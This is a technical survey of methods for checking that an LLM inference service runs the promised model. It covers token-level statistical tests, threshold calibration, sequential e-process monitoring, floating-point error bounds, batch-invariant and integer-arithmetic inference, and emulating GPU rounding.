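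The test is much weaker against mild quantisation of small models. Cai and colleagues found that it detected 8-bit versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. For two 70-billion-parameter models, it did no better than chance when the service used the 8-bit version for only a fifth of its answers. Formatting can also distort its results. One service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place, and the test flagged the service in every trial. After researchers restored the space, the test flagged it in 21% of trials.

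*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to the tools that an AI agent chooses to call. It sorts each choice into one of a fixed set of options, so the MMD becomes the squared distance between two lists of frequencies, as in the colour example.

The trials with the missing space come from Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, who propose an alternative that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The verifier generates 100 answers of its own to the same prompt and scores all 101 by how far down the reference model's ranking their tokens lie, using the average logarithm of the rank. It then calculates where the service's answer falls among the others:

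r = (number of reference answers with a lower score + U × number of ties) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the reference model, r is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The verifier checks whether the values of r from 100 prompts are spread evenly over that range. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, which makes it hard for a service to recognise the test.

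Zhu and colleagues simulated services that replaced between none and all of their answers with those of a quantised model, and averaged the detection rate over this range. For 4-bit versions of three models, the average was between 39% and 64%. For 8-bit versions of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, it was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

Karvonen and colleagues report that Token-DiFR detects 8-bit quantisation within a few thousand tokens. The rank test needs a similar amount of the service's output, up to 30 tokens for each of 100 prompts. This comparison is inexact because the models differ and Zhu and colleagues' average includes services that replace only some answers. The verifier's work differs more clearly, since Token-DiFR needs one prefill for each answer, while the rank test requires the verifier to generate 10,000 answers of its own.

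## How large a difference should the verifier accept?

To turn a score into a decision, the verifier needs a cutoff. Karvonen and colleagues treat the choice of cutoff as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the prover followed the specification and benign noise explains every difference. The alternative, H₁, is that the prover departed from it, for example by using other weights or a different temperature. The verifier combines the scores of many tokens into one number S and rejects the batch if

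S > τ,

where τ is the tolerance.

The verifier can err by rejecting an honest batch (a false alarm) or accepting a faulty one (a miss). A higher τ causes fewer false alarms and more misses. The verifier can measure the false-alarm rate by producing honest runs itself, but it cannot measure one overall miss rate because H₁ covers every possible fault, including very small ones. The usual approach is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, find the τ that gives it, and then test which known faults the check detects. If a batch passes, the prover may still have departed from the specification by too little to stand out from the noise.

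The false-alarm rate has to be low if faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 batches are faulty, and a check with a false-alarm rate of 1% catches 9 of them. It also rejects about 100 correct batches, so more than 90% of its alarms are false. With such a check, the sensible response to an alarm is to run a second check on more data.

### Setting the threshold from honest runs

The procedure has six steps.

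1. Choose the honest configurations, meaning the GPU types, parallel layouts and serving programs that the specification allows.
2. Collect a calibration set by generating answers in those configurations on trusted machines. The prompts and answer lengths should resemble those of the traffic to be checked.
3. Score the answers by replaying them exactly as in a real check, and combine the scores in batches of the size that the check will use.
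4. Choose a false-alarm rate, such as 1%.
5. Set τ at the score that only this share of honest batches exceeds.
6. Test the threshold on honest runs that played no part in the earlier steps, and on runs with known faults.

The right threshold depends on batch size because averages vary less in larger batches. If token scores were independent, making a batch four times as large would halve the spread of its average. A threshold set for 1,000-token batches would then be too loose for batches of 4,000 tokens and too strict for batches of 250.

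Large batches also require a lot of calibration data. A million tokens make only 100 separate batches of 10,000, so the cutoff for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the highest-scoring batch. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that practitioners may prefer to fit a parametric model, which estimates low false-alarm rates more precisely. The cutoff then depends on how well the fitted curve describes rare high scores.

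The held-out data in step 6 should come from different prompts than the rest of the data. Karvonen and colleagues split their data by token, so tokens from one answer could end up in both halves. Because mismatches cluster within answers, testing on such a split may understate how much new answers vary. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting their data by prompt.

The parties should also fix the threshold before any check. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a neural network one operation at a time. The model's owner publishes the thresholds together with hashes of the weights and the network's structure, so nobody can change the thresholds during a dispute. If the model is open, others can repeat the calibration to check that the owner has not set the thresholds too loosely.

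### Matched and pooled baselines

A matched baseline contains honest runs that use the same GPU type, parallel layout and serving program as the prover. A pooled baseline combines runs from several acceptable configurations, as Karvonen and colleagues did in their experiments.

With a pooled baseline, the verifier can use one threshold for many providers, or for one provider that moves work between machines. But noisy configurations widen the range of scores that the verifier accepts. The wider range hardly affected detection for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, but because of it, Token-DiFR needed a matched baseline to detect a temperature of 1.1 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

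A pooled false-alarm rate is an average over configurations. Suppose five configurations contribute equally to the pool and the verifier sets τ so that 1% of all honest batches fail. If every failure comes from the noisiest configuration, an honest provider using it fails 5% of its checks, while honest providers using the other four never fail. The verifier could calculate a threshold for each configuration and apply the highest to everyone. This keeps every honest provider's failure rate at or below 1%, but weakens the check. If providers must declare their configuration in advance, the verifier can use a separate threshold for each one.

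Someone must also decide which configurations belong in the pool. Honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software used the same weights and precision as the vLLM runs, but their highest Token-DiFR scores were about as large as those caused by an FP8 cache. If the pool includes the Hugging Face runs, the verifier has to accept differences that large. Karvonen and colleagues excluded them for this reason, but add that the user ultimately has to judge whether such differences are acceptable.

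Which differences count as benign noise therefore depends partly on the customer. A customer who cares only about the quality of answers might accept both the Hugging Face software and the FP8 cache, but one whose contract forbids a compressed cache needs a stricter threshold. That customer should also name the permitted software in the specification, because a provider that honestly used the Hugging Face software could otherwise fail the check.

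Pooling also means that a provider whose setup happens to match the verifier's will score lower than most of the honest pool. A low score is no reason for suspicion, so Karvonen and colleagues count only unusually high scores as evidence of a fault.

### Using a known change as a yardstick

Running a model in every acceptable configuration takes a lot of work. For everyday use, Karvonen and colleagues suggest keeping a single reference implementation and changing it by a known amount, for example by switching on an FP8 cache or raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The verifier replays answers from the changed version, uses their scores as the limit, and flags any provider that deviates more.

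The verifier can let a provider differ from the reference by as much as an FP8 cache would. This tolerance has a practical meaning and requires only one type of machine, but the verifier can then no longer detect an FP8 cache or any fault with a smaller effect.

The yardstick may also be too strict, because it relies on an assumed level of honest noise rather than a measured one. A limit on mismatched tokens based on an FP8 cache would have rejected the honest Hugging Face run of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The verifier should therefore test the limit on at least a few real configurations.

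The change must also affect the quantity that the verifier compares. A higher temperature can serve as a yardstick for token scores, but not for activation fingerprints, which it leaves unchanged.

### Clipping extreme scores

A single extreme score can distort an average. If one token in a batch of 1,000 has a Token-DiFR score of 20, it adds 0.02 to the batch average, half the increase that 4-bit weights caused in Llama 3.1 8B. An honest run can produce such a score when rounding moves a token just outside the verifier's top-p filter.

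The verifier therefore clips the scores, replacing every value above a limit with the limit. Karvonen and colleagues derive the limit from honest runs. If they set it at the 99.9th percentile, for example, one honest token in 1,000 scores above it. They also replace the infinite scores of filtered tokens with the limit, but exclude those scores when calculating the percentile. In their experiments, a well-chosen limit could reduce the number of tokens needed to detect a fault by a factor of more than five.

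The best limit depends on the fault. Quantisation changes many scores slightly, and a limit at the 99.9th percentile generally detected it well. A rare sampling bug produces a few very large scores, which that limit would mostly remove, so the 99.999th percentile worked better.

A verifier does not know which fault to expect, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several detectors side by side, including cross-entropy. Each detector adds false alarms, so five with a false-alarm rate of 1% each could together reject up to 5% of honest batches. To limit the total to at most 1%, the verifier can set each detector's rate to 0.2%.

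### Conformal calibration

A percentile from a limited calibration set is only an estimate. Conformal calibration guarantees a false-alarm rate without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. The verifier ranks a new response's score s among the scores of n honest responses and calculates

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

If the new response is honest and comes from the same source as the calibration responses, its score is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. A verifier that rejects when p is 1% or less therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

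With 125 calibration responses, the smallest possible p is 1/126, or about 0.8%. A response fails at the 1% level only if it scores higher than all 125. With fewer than 99 calibration responses, p is always above 1%, so no response can fail.

The guarantee holds on average over all honest responses, so false alarms may still cluster in certain kinds of text. Near-ties are more common where the model has several plausible continuations, and a single cutoff could flag honest tokens more often there. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address this in a companion paper, *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, due in December 2026. They say their method groups tokens by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidates, and equalises the false-alarm rate across the groups. It also includes a test for whole responses, which controls the error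 when applied once.

### Why repeated checks need a different rule

A verifier that monitors a service looks at it many times. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 1% and the checks are independent, the probability that an honest prover fails at least once in 100 checks is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

After 500 checks it is more than 99%. A stricter threshold only delays the first false alarm.

If the verifier knows how many checks it will make, it can divide the permitted error rate among them. A total of 1% over 1,000 checks leaves 0.001% for each, and establishing a rate that low would take a very large calibration set. The verifier would also judge each response separately, so it would never raise an alarm over many responses that were each only slightly suspicious.

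Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a hard alarm, which goes off at the first token that an earlier classifier labels dangerous. The classifier does so when a token is very unlikely under the agreed seed and ranks low among the model's raw logits. For each of the four models, at least 98% of simulated streams of 250 honest responses set off the alarm. The classifier's designers had left users to decide how to combine results over time, so this is a failure of the alarm rule rather than the classifier.

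### Accumulating evidence with an e-process

As an alternative, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that a verifier can check after every response. It works like a series of bets. The verifier starts with one unit of play money and, before each response, stakes part of its money on that response being suspicious. The odds prevent these bets from making a profit on average if the prover is honest, so growth to 200 units is strong evidence of a change.

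The bets concern margin events. At each position, the verifier adds the seeded random draws to its logits and finds the margin, which is the gap between the two highest results. A response triggers the event for a threshold b if it contains at least one mismatched token where the margin is b or more. The method uses seven values of b, which for Llama 3.2 3B range from 0 to 2.29. Honest responses trigger the event often at b = 0, where any mismatch counts, but rarely at the highest value.

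With seven values, the verifier need not decide in advance whether to look for many small deviations or a few large ones. Each response is recorded as one yes or no for each event, however many mismatches it contains, so mismatches that cluster within a response do not invalidate the calculation.

The researchers used 125 honest responses to choose the values of b and another 125 to estimate how often honest responses trigger each event. The observed share could be too low by chance, so they replaced it with a Clopper–Pearson upper bound. For k events in n responses, this is the rate q at which k or fewer events would have only a small probability η:

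Σ (from r = 0 to k) C(n, r) qʳ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʳ = η.

C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r responses out of n. The researchers allowed a total probability of 0.005 that any of the seven bounds would be too low, so each has η = 0.005/7 ≈ 0.000714. If none of the 125 responses triggers an event, only the term for r = 0 remains:

(1 − q)¹²⁵ = 0.000714

q = 1 − 0.000714^(1/125) ≈ 0.056.

The monitor therefore uses 5.6% as the upper bound on the share of honest responses that may trigger an event never seen in calibration. More data would lower this bound, to about 0.6% if no events occurred in 1,250 responses.

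After each new response, the monitor multiplies the evidence for an event by

E = 1 + λ(A − q).

A is 1 if the response triggered the event and 0 if it did not. The stake, λ, depends only on earlier responses. To set it before response number j, the monitor first estimates how often the event now occurs:

r = (number of earlier responses with the event + ½) / j.

It then calculates

λ = (r − q) / (q(1 − q)).

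If r were the true rate, this stake would make the evidence grow fastest in the long run. If the formula gives a negative value, the monitor sets λ to zero and places no bet. It also limits λ to 0.5/q, so that a response without the event reduces the evidence by at most half.

The next table follows one event with the bound of 5.6% through an invented series of six responses.

| Response | Event? | Estimated rate r | Stake λ | Factor E | Evidence so far |
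|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.50 | 8.35 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | No | 0.25 | 3.65 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.17 | 2.08 | 2.96 | 1.25 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.38 | 6.00 | 6.66 | 8.3 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.50 | 8.35 | 8.88 | 74 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.58 | 8.88 (limit) | 9.38 | 690 |

The monitor averages the evidence from all seven events and raises the alarm when the average reaches 1/α. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set α to 0.005, so the alarm level is 200. One event alone can raise the alarm if its evidence reaches 1,400. In the example, a fifth suspicious response in a row would raise that evidence to about 6,500. The alarm might come sooner, because a mismatch at a wide margin also triggers every event with a smaller b.

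If an honest response triggers the event with probability at most q, the expected value of A − q is zero or less, so the expected value of E is at most 1 for any permitted λ. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. Adding the 0.005 for a bad calibration gives a total false-alarm probability of at most 1%, even if monitoring never stops.

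In the experiments, none of the 1,000 simulated streams of 250 honest responses raised an alarm for any model. These streams reused the same 250 responses in different combinations, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams. When outputs were deliberately altered, detection ranged from an alarm in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, to no alarms within 250. Small alterations were hardest to detect in the two mixture-of-experts models, whose honest mismatches at wide margins raised the bounds.

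The 1% guarantee applies only if the monitored traffic has the same kind of prompts, model, hardware and software as the calibration set, and if the server was trustworthy during calibration. Answers longer than the 512 tokens used in the experiments are more likely to contain a mismatch, so honest responses could trigger events more often than the bounds allow. A busy service with changing batch sizes would also need its own calibration.

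### Bounds from the arithmetic itself

Calibration measures how much honest runs differ on the machines and inputs that somebody has tried. An analytic bound instead limits the rounding error by calculation. In the standard model of computer arithmetic, each addition or multiplication returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u. For the 32-bit format, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. The error in a sum of n terms is then at most

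γ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

This covers the worst case, in which every rounding error is as large as possible and pushes the result in the same direction. In practice, many errors cancel. If they are independent and average zero, a smaller value of γ, about 4u√(n − 1), holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

For a sum of 2,560 terms, the worst-case γ is 0.00015 and the probabilistic γ is 0.000012. If the terms have an average size of 0.01, their sizes add up to 25.6, so the error is at most 0.0039 in the worst case or 0.0003 under the probabilistic bound.

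Yao and colleagues extend such bounds to operations with several steps. At each step, they add the error inherited from the inputs to the new rounding error:

ε ≤ Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ| εᵢ + u|f|.

Here f is the result of the step, εᵢ is the error in input xᵢ, and the derivative measures how strongly that input affects the result. For softmax, the program tracks the error through subtracting the largest logit, taking exponentials, adding them up and dividing. The researchers wrote similar rules for 35 other common operations. They check each operation separately, starting from inputs on which both parties agree, because they consider it impractical to carry the bounds from one operation to the next in deep networks.

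TAO combines these bounds with measured thresholds. The thresholds come from running 50 inputs per model on four types of Nvidia GPU and comparing the outputs of every operation between each pair of GPUs. TAO sets limits on percentiles of the absolute and relative differences, rather than on each number in an output, because the size of an output varies with the input. Each limit is the largest value found for that percentile, multiplied by 3 as a safety margin. An output fails if any percentile of its differences exceeds the corresponding limit.

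Yao and colleagues report that the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the analytic bounds for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In the language model Qwen3-8B, the differences were mostly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while the bounds were mostly between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². For ResNet-152, an image classifier, both were around 10⁻⁵, although some analytic bounds were much larger.

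To test each limit, the researchers altered a network's internal values as far as the limit allowed and tried to make the network give a particular wrong answer. The table gives the highest success rate for any group of target answers. BERT-large is an older language model, used here to classify texts.

| Limit on each operation | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 58.6% | 12.6% |
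| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured differences × 3 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row do not show that the tolerance protects every token. Judging by the paper's averages, even the easiest group of target tokens for Qwen3-8B started roughly 18 logits behind the winning token. The failed attempts under the measured limits narrowed this gap by about 2 logits. A change of that size could reverse the order of two tokens that were already close, and at a near-tie, rounding in an honest run can do the same. Yao and colleagues propose an agreed tie-break rule for near-ties, but two honest runs may compute gaps that fall on opposite sides of the rule's threshold.

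Honest runs on 1,000 inputs produced no false alarms with the measured thresholds. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

An analytic bound holds only if the hardware rounds as the formula assumes. TAO assumes that each operation rounds to the nearest representable number, but Nvidia's tensor cores simply cut off the extra digits. Cutting them off can make the error at each step larger, and it breaks the probabilistic bound's assumption that the errors average zero. Cooper and colleagues also warn that modern Nvidia GPUs typically perform nominally 32-bit matrix products in TF32, a format that keeps only 10 bits after the leading digit of each input instead of 23. Yao and colleagues turned TF32 off.

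Their experiments also used 32-bit arithmetic throughout, whereas many language models run in bfloat16. Rounding a single result to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%, so a verifier for those models would need new bounds and a new calibration.

Measured thresholds may also become outdated when a prover installs a new GPU, driver or kernel. Yao and colleagues recommend listing the permitted configurations, calibrating for each, and updating the thresholds when honest runs on new equipment begin to fail. An analytic bound needs no update if the new equipment follows the same rounding rules. TAO therefore uses the analytic bound as a quick test that requires no calibration data. It immediately rejects any result outside the bound, then checks the remaining results against the tighter measured thresholds.

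A dishonest prover can also use any difference that the tolerance allows an honest prover. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis show that, for search embeddings, the resulting exposure can be calculated in advance.

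## Can both sides be made to produce exactly the same bits?

If the prover and the verifier always produced identical bits, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero and would not need a calibration set or a cutoff.

The prover and verifier can produce exactly the same bits in three ways. The prover can change its serving software so that it always adds a request's numbers in the same order. It can run the model in integer arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't change the sum. Or it can leave its software unchanged and record enough detail for the verifier to reproduce the rounding.

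### Kernels with a fixed order of addition

Using batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab got a single answer to a prompt about Richard Feynman that had previously produced 80 different ones. These kernels add the terms of each sum in the same order for every batch size. In a transformer, only normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention add many terms together.

Normalisation rescales each token's values by their average size. The batch-invariant kernel gives all of one token's values to a single processing unit, which adds them in a fixed order. When there are few tokens, an ordinary kernel would divide each sum among several units to avoid leaving most of them idle. That would change the rounding, so the batch-invariant kernel leaves them idle. For matrix multiplication, the company compiles one kernel configuration and uses it for all shapes, even where a split-K kernel would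 be faster.

Attention is harder because its sums run over all earlier tokens. Ordinary kernels divide these tokens into equal parts to keep the GPU busy during decode, and the number of parts depends on the batch. With 1,000 earlier tokens, a kernel might use four parts of 250 in one batch and two parts of 500 in another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each part instead of the number of parts, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

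Some attention kernels also process stored tokens separately from new ones. With blocks of 32 tokens, 80 stored tokens take up three blocks and 48 new ones take up two, for a total of five, whereas 128 new tokens would take up only four. The company's software writes the new values into the store before processing everything as one sequence, which gives four blocks in both cases. A token therefore gets the same rounding in prefill and decode, so a verifier can replay an answer in one fast prefill and still match the original bits.

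### How much speed does batch invariance cost?

Thinking Machines Lab's matrix kernels were about 20% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's library. The slowdown was larger in a complete service, although Cankaya gives this figure as the throughput loss of the whole method. On one GPU, the standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. The company had put little effort into making these kernels fast.

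*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested the same matrix kernels on a multiplication from Llama 3.1 8B. The kernels peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, 63% below the 527 trillion that cuBLAS reached. The paper also tested SGLang, another widely used serving program, whose deterministic mode is built on batch-invariant kernels. This mode reduced throughput by 24–36% across eight workloads.

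Better kernels may remove most of this overhead. According to Cankaya, the Chinese company DeepSeek claims in the technical report on its V4 models that its batch-invariant kernels add minimal overhead overall and negligible overhead in decoding. DeepSeek is assessing its own software, but it runs very large mixture-of-experts models with these kernels.

### A fixed hardware and software stack

Batch-invariant kernels still give different results on different types of GPU. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that also fixes the hardware and software. Each request specifies the GPU architecture, the driver version, the sampling settings, the seed and the hash of a container (a package holding all the software). Everyone who runs or checks the request must use the same GPU product.

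The company wrote its own matrix kernels, which add partial sums in a fixed pattern of pairs, such as (v₁ + v₂) + (v₃ + v₄), and use no atomic additions. Operators must also turn off any software that picks kernels by timing them. The company reports that its kernels reach 95–98% of cuBLAS's throughput on GPUs of the H100's generation.

To test the platform, Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 servers and hashed each prompt together with its logits and output tokens. All the hashes matched over 10,000 runs, even when the number of GPUs differed. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100, although the logits differed by only about 0.0000001. The reported tests varied the machine and the number of GPUs but not the batch size, so they do not show how the platform behaves under changing load.

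During testing, faulty memory once produced different results, so the team began requiring error-correcting memory. With a tolerance of zero, a single bit flipped by a hardware fault looks the same as cheating. A verifier that finds a mismatch should therefore repeat its own run before accusing the prover.

### Generating first and checking afterwards

All requests in a batch pass through the same kernels, so one request that requires repeatable output can slow down all the others. Gond and colleagues measured 845 tokens per second from SGLang with ten simultaneous requests and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh request required repeatable output, the whole batch switched to batch-invariant kernels and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

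LLM-42 instead generates tokens with ordinary kernels and then checks them in passes of a fixed shape. In most GPU kernels, the order of addition depends on the shape of the input, so a pass that always has the same shape always rounds the same way, whatever else the server is doing. With a window of four tokens, the cycle works as follows.

1. The server gets the first answer token from a prefill that it does not mix arbitrarily with other requests.
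2. It decodes three more tokens in ordinary, changing batches and holds them back from the customer.
3. It feeds all four tokens through the model in one pass of fixed shape, which gives a prediction for each of the next four positions.
4. If the three held-back tokens match the predictions, the server releases them together with the fourth prediction. If the second one differs, the server releases the first, puts the prediction in place of the second, and discards the third.
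5. It replaces the values it stored during decode with those from the checking pass, so that the earlier rounding cannot affect later tokens.

Every pass produces at least one new token. Near the end of an answer, the server adds dummy tokens to keep the shape the same.

Checking takes up to 0.75 milliseconds per token in small windows but only 0.05 in a window of 512, because the GPU works more efficiently on many tokens at once. However, the server has to discard everything in the window after a mismatch, so larger windows lead to more recomputation. In one test, the server had to recompute an extra 6.8% of tokens with windows of 32 and 46.4% with windows of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small windows from several requests in a single pass.

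In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% fewer than the ordinary server. When every request needed repeatable output, it recomputed between 0% and 11% of tokens, depending on the workload. It was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

An outside verifier could in principle reproduce such answers without a log of batch sizes, because every released token matches the output of a pass of known shape. The verifier would still need the same type of GPU and the same software.

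### Do deterministic modes give identical bits?

Qin and colleagues define determinism for a serving system with a fixed model, number formats and platform. Any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state must produce bit-identical logits and the same tokens at every output position that both reach. This must hold even if the server batches the requests differently, divides their prompts differently, or reuses stored results for only one of them.

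The definition does not require correct answers. A server that always made the same mistake would satisfy it.

The team had earlier found many mismatches in vLLM's default mode. They then ran the same tests on vLLM's and SGLang's modes for repeatable results, each with two sets of attention kernels. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations passed all 784 comparisons. The fourth, SGLang with attention kernels written in Triton (a language for GPU programs), gave identical results in only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decode.

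With Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations had mismatches in every type of test. The table shows how many comparisons were identical.

| Software and attention kernels | Different batches | Different prompt chunks | Prefill and decode | Stored results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM batch-invariant, FlashAttention-3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
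| SGLang deterministic, FlashAttention-3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

Qin and colleagues do not call these mismatches bugs, because a mode may do what its developers intended and still fall short of the full definition. But a verifier has to test the exact model and kernels the prover uses rather than rely on the name of a mode. The comparison of prefill and decode again matters most for replay.

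Vosti, the team's system, selects its kernels at startup, based only on the model and the hardware. If a computation needs a configuration not on its list, Vosti rejects the computation instead of searching for a fast configuration. It reuses stored results only after checking that the earlier tokens match exactly.

The team also proved that these rules are enough. One proof, checked by the program Verus, shows that a request's logits depend only on its own tokens and not on scheduling or stored results. A second tool proves that the kernels perform the same operations in the same order for every batch and however the text is divided. The proofs assume that the Triton compiler works correctly and that the two parts fit together as described.

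Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. On an H200, it decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both programs' default modes. With Vosti's guarantee, a replay would need a shorter record, because a verifier with the same setup would not need to know batch sizes or which earlier request had filled the store.

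### Running the model in integers

Integer addition involves no rounding, so 256 + 1 + 1 is 258 in any order. A model that uses only integers can therefore give the same output on any machine, as long as its specification fixes the size of every number and the rule for every division.

Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference*, describes a program of this kind called tritify. (Karim's company, Pelloran, sells services based on it.) The program first converts each weight w in a table to a whole number c:

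c = round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 265,720.

If the largest weight is 1, neighbouring values are about 0.0000038 apart. During a run, the program multiplies and adds these whole numbers exactly. When a result has to be rescaled, the program calculates

round(c × m / 2ᵏ)

with whole numbers m and k, so this step also has only one right answer. Exponentials come from a table of integers that the program builds in advance.

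For 512 tokens, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B produced logits with the same hash on an Apple M3 Max and an AMD server processor, which use different instruction sets. Karim also split GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with 107 billion parameters, across three machines. Together they produced the same seven-token answer as a single machine, with matching hashes at all 46 layers. The evidence for GPUs is limited to one matrix multiplication on an Apple chip.

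The conversion changes the model slightly. On the 512 tokens, the integer and floating-point versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B had the same top token at 509 positions, and the other three were near-ties. This 0.6% disagreement is about as large as the 1% that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found in the same model when they changed the batch size in bfloat16. Other conversions can change a model much more. Agreement was 86.3% for Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B.

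Speed is a bigger problem. Tritify took 11.4 seconds to process the 512 tokens, or about 45 tokens per second, even after optimisations that made it almost 12 times as fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, vLLM generated about 3,800 tokens per second on a GPU with a model 16 times as large. The hardware and tasks differ, but the gap is far too wide to be a matter of tuning, and Karim doesn't claim to compete on speed. The converted model is also about 25% larger than the 16-bit original.

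Tritify's results still depend on the batch, because the program sets the scale of its intermediate values from the largest value in the whole table it is processing. Another request in the batch can change that scale, as in the 8-bit embedding models that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested. Karim also found that prefill and decode gave different bits, although the top tokens stayed the same. A verifier that replayed an answer by prefill would therefore see a mismatch in an honest run.

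A separate scale for each token, or a fixed one, would solve this. Karim reports that another program, Barry's detllm, already has this property. It runs Qwen3-0.6B in integer arithmetic and produces the same hash on two generations of Nvidia GPU and on AMD, Intel and Apple processors.

A matching hash is weak evidence of correctness, as an error in Karim's own work shows. An early version of tritify used 0.000001 instead of 0.00001 for a small constant in the normalisation step of OLMoE-1B-7B. Six machines running this version all produced the same hash, yet it chose the same experts as the original model in only 45.5% of cases. After the correction, the figure was 99.2% (508 of 512). The November preprint defers the code's address and several hashes to a later release, so outsiders cannot yet repeat its tests.

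### Reproducing a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor

The serving software may not need to change, because unmodified programs nearly always repeated their results exactly in Cankaya's tests on the same type of GPU. For verifiers without that GPU, Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of the GPU's result, and the prover only has to keep the record.

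The emulator covers Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, each made up of an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block processes each token separately through three matrix multiplications.

At the lowest level, the emulator aligns numbers and cuts off digits exactly as the tensor cores do. On an A100, two binary digits remain before the point and 24 after it.

The running total takes part in this alignment, so the emulator has to add the groups of products in the same order as the chip. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If the running total is 256 and the next step adds 0.6 and 0.6, the chip has room only for whole numbers, so it cuts both 0.6s to zero and returns 256. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.2, which it cuts to 1 when it adds 256, and it returns 257.

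Above the level of the tensor cores, the kernel sets the order of addition. Cankaya began with CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source library of matrix kernels. PyTorch, the framework most serving programs run on, normally uses cuBLAS instead. The source code of cuBLAS is secret, but software can query the library to find out which kernel it would use for a given shape. Cankaya recorded these choices in a catalogue for each type of GPU. The choices followed no obvious rule, but the kernels used only four patterns of addition. A catalogue of hundreds of thousands of shapes takes up a few megabytes.

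Cankaya ran the GPU's built-in instructions for approximating exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots on real hardware for every possible input and saved the results. The emulator can then copy these approximations by looking them up, without a GPU.

The hardest part was FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention program. It processes earlier tokens in blocks and keeps two running values, the highest score so far (m) and a sum of exponentials (l). After each block it updates the sum:

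l_new = l_old × 2^(m_old − m_new) + Σ 2^(s − m_new),

where s runs over the scores in the new block. Suppose m is 3, l is 1.5, and the next block has scores of 5 and 4. The new maximum is 5, and the new sum is 1.5 × 2⁻² + 2⁰ + 2⁻¹ = 1.875.

The division into blocks can affect the final result because the GPU rounds at each update. The source code multiplies by 2^(m_old − m_new) and then adds the first new term, but the compiler merges these two operations, so the GPU rounds once instead of twice. The emulator has to merge them too, round to bfloat16 wherever the GPU writes results to memory, and use the sines and cosines from Nvidia's library instead of the processor's own.

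Different sources of error roughly add up, which helped Cankaya find them. Each correction to the emulator brought its output closer to the GPU's.

### How exact is the emulator?

Cankaya compared the emulator's bfloat16 values with those of real GPUs at lengths from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The table shows the differences in the feed-forward block.

| GPU | Compared with CUTLASS | Compared with cuBLAS |
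|---|---|---|
| A100 | None | None |
| L40S | None | None |
| H100 | None | None from 250 tokens up; 37.9% of one multiplication's results at 100 tokens |
| L40 | None | Without the catalogue, 42.1% of the block's results at 256 tokens and 16.7% at 8,000 |

The L40 figures show how much the catalogue matters. The emulator followed CUTLASS's order of addition on that GPU, but the real model used cuBLAS, so many values differed, typically by one or two units in the last binary digit. The mismatch on the H100 comes from nvjet, a family of secret kernels that cuBLAS sometimes uses for short sequences and that Cankaya has not modelled.

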